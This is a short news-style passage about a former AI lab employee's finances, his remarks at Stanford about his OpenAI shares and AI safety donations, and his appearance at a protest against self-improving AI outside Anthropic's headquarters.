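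His financial decisions are also hard to explain simply. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, but kept his shares in OpenAI. When he was asked at Stanford on 9 November why he would not give up the shares, he replied "I like money, bro" and called the stake "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. A few days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations.

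At the same event he said he was not sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. He did not rule out going back. Ten days later, on Anthropic's first day as a public company, he stood outside its San Francisco headquarters, where people were protesting against self-improving AI. He told AFP that he would ideally do safety research but thought there was no longer enough time for it. He called slowing the companies down "a political problem now, not a technical problem".
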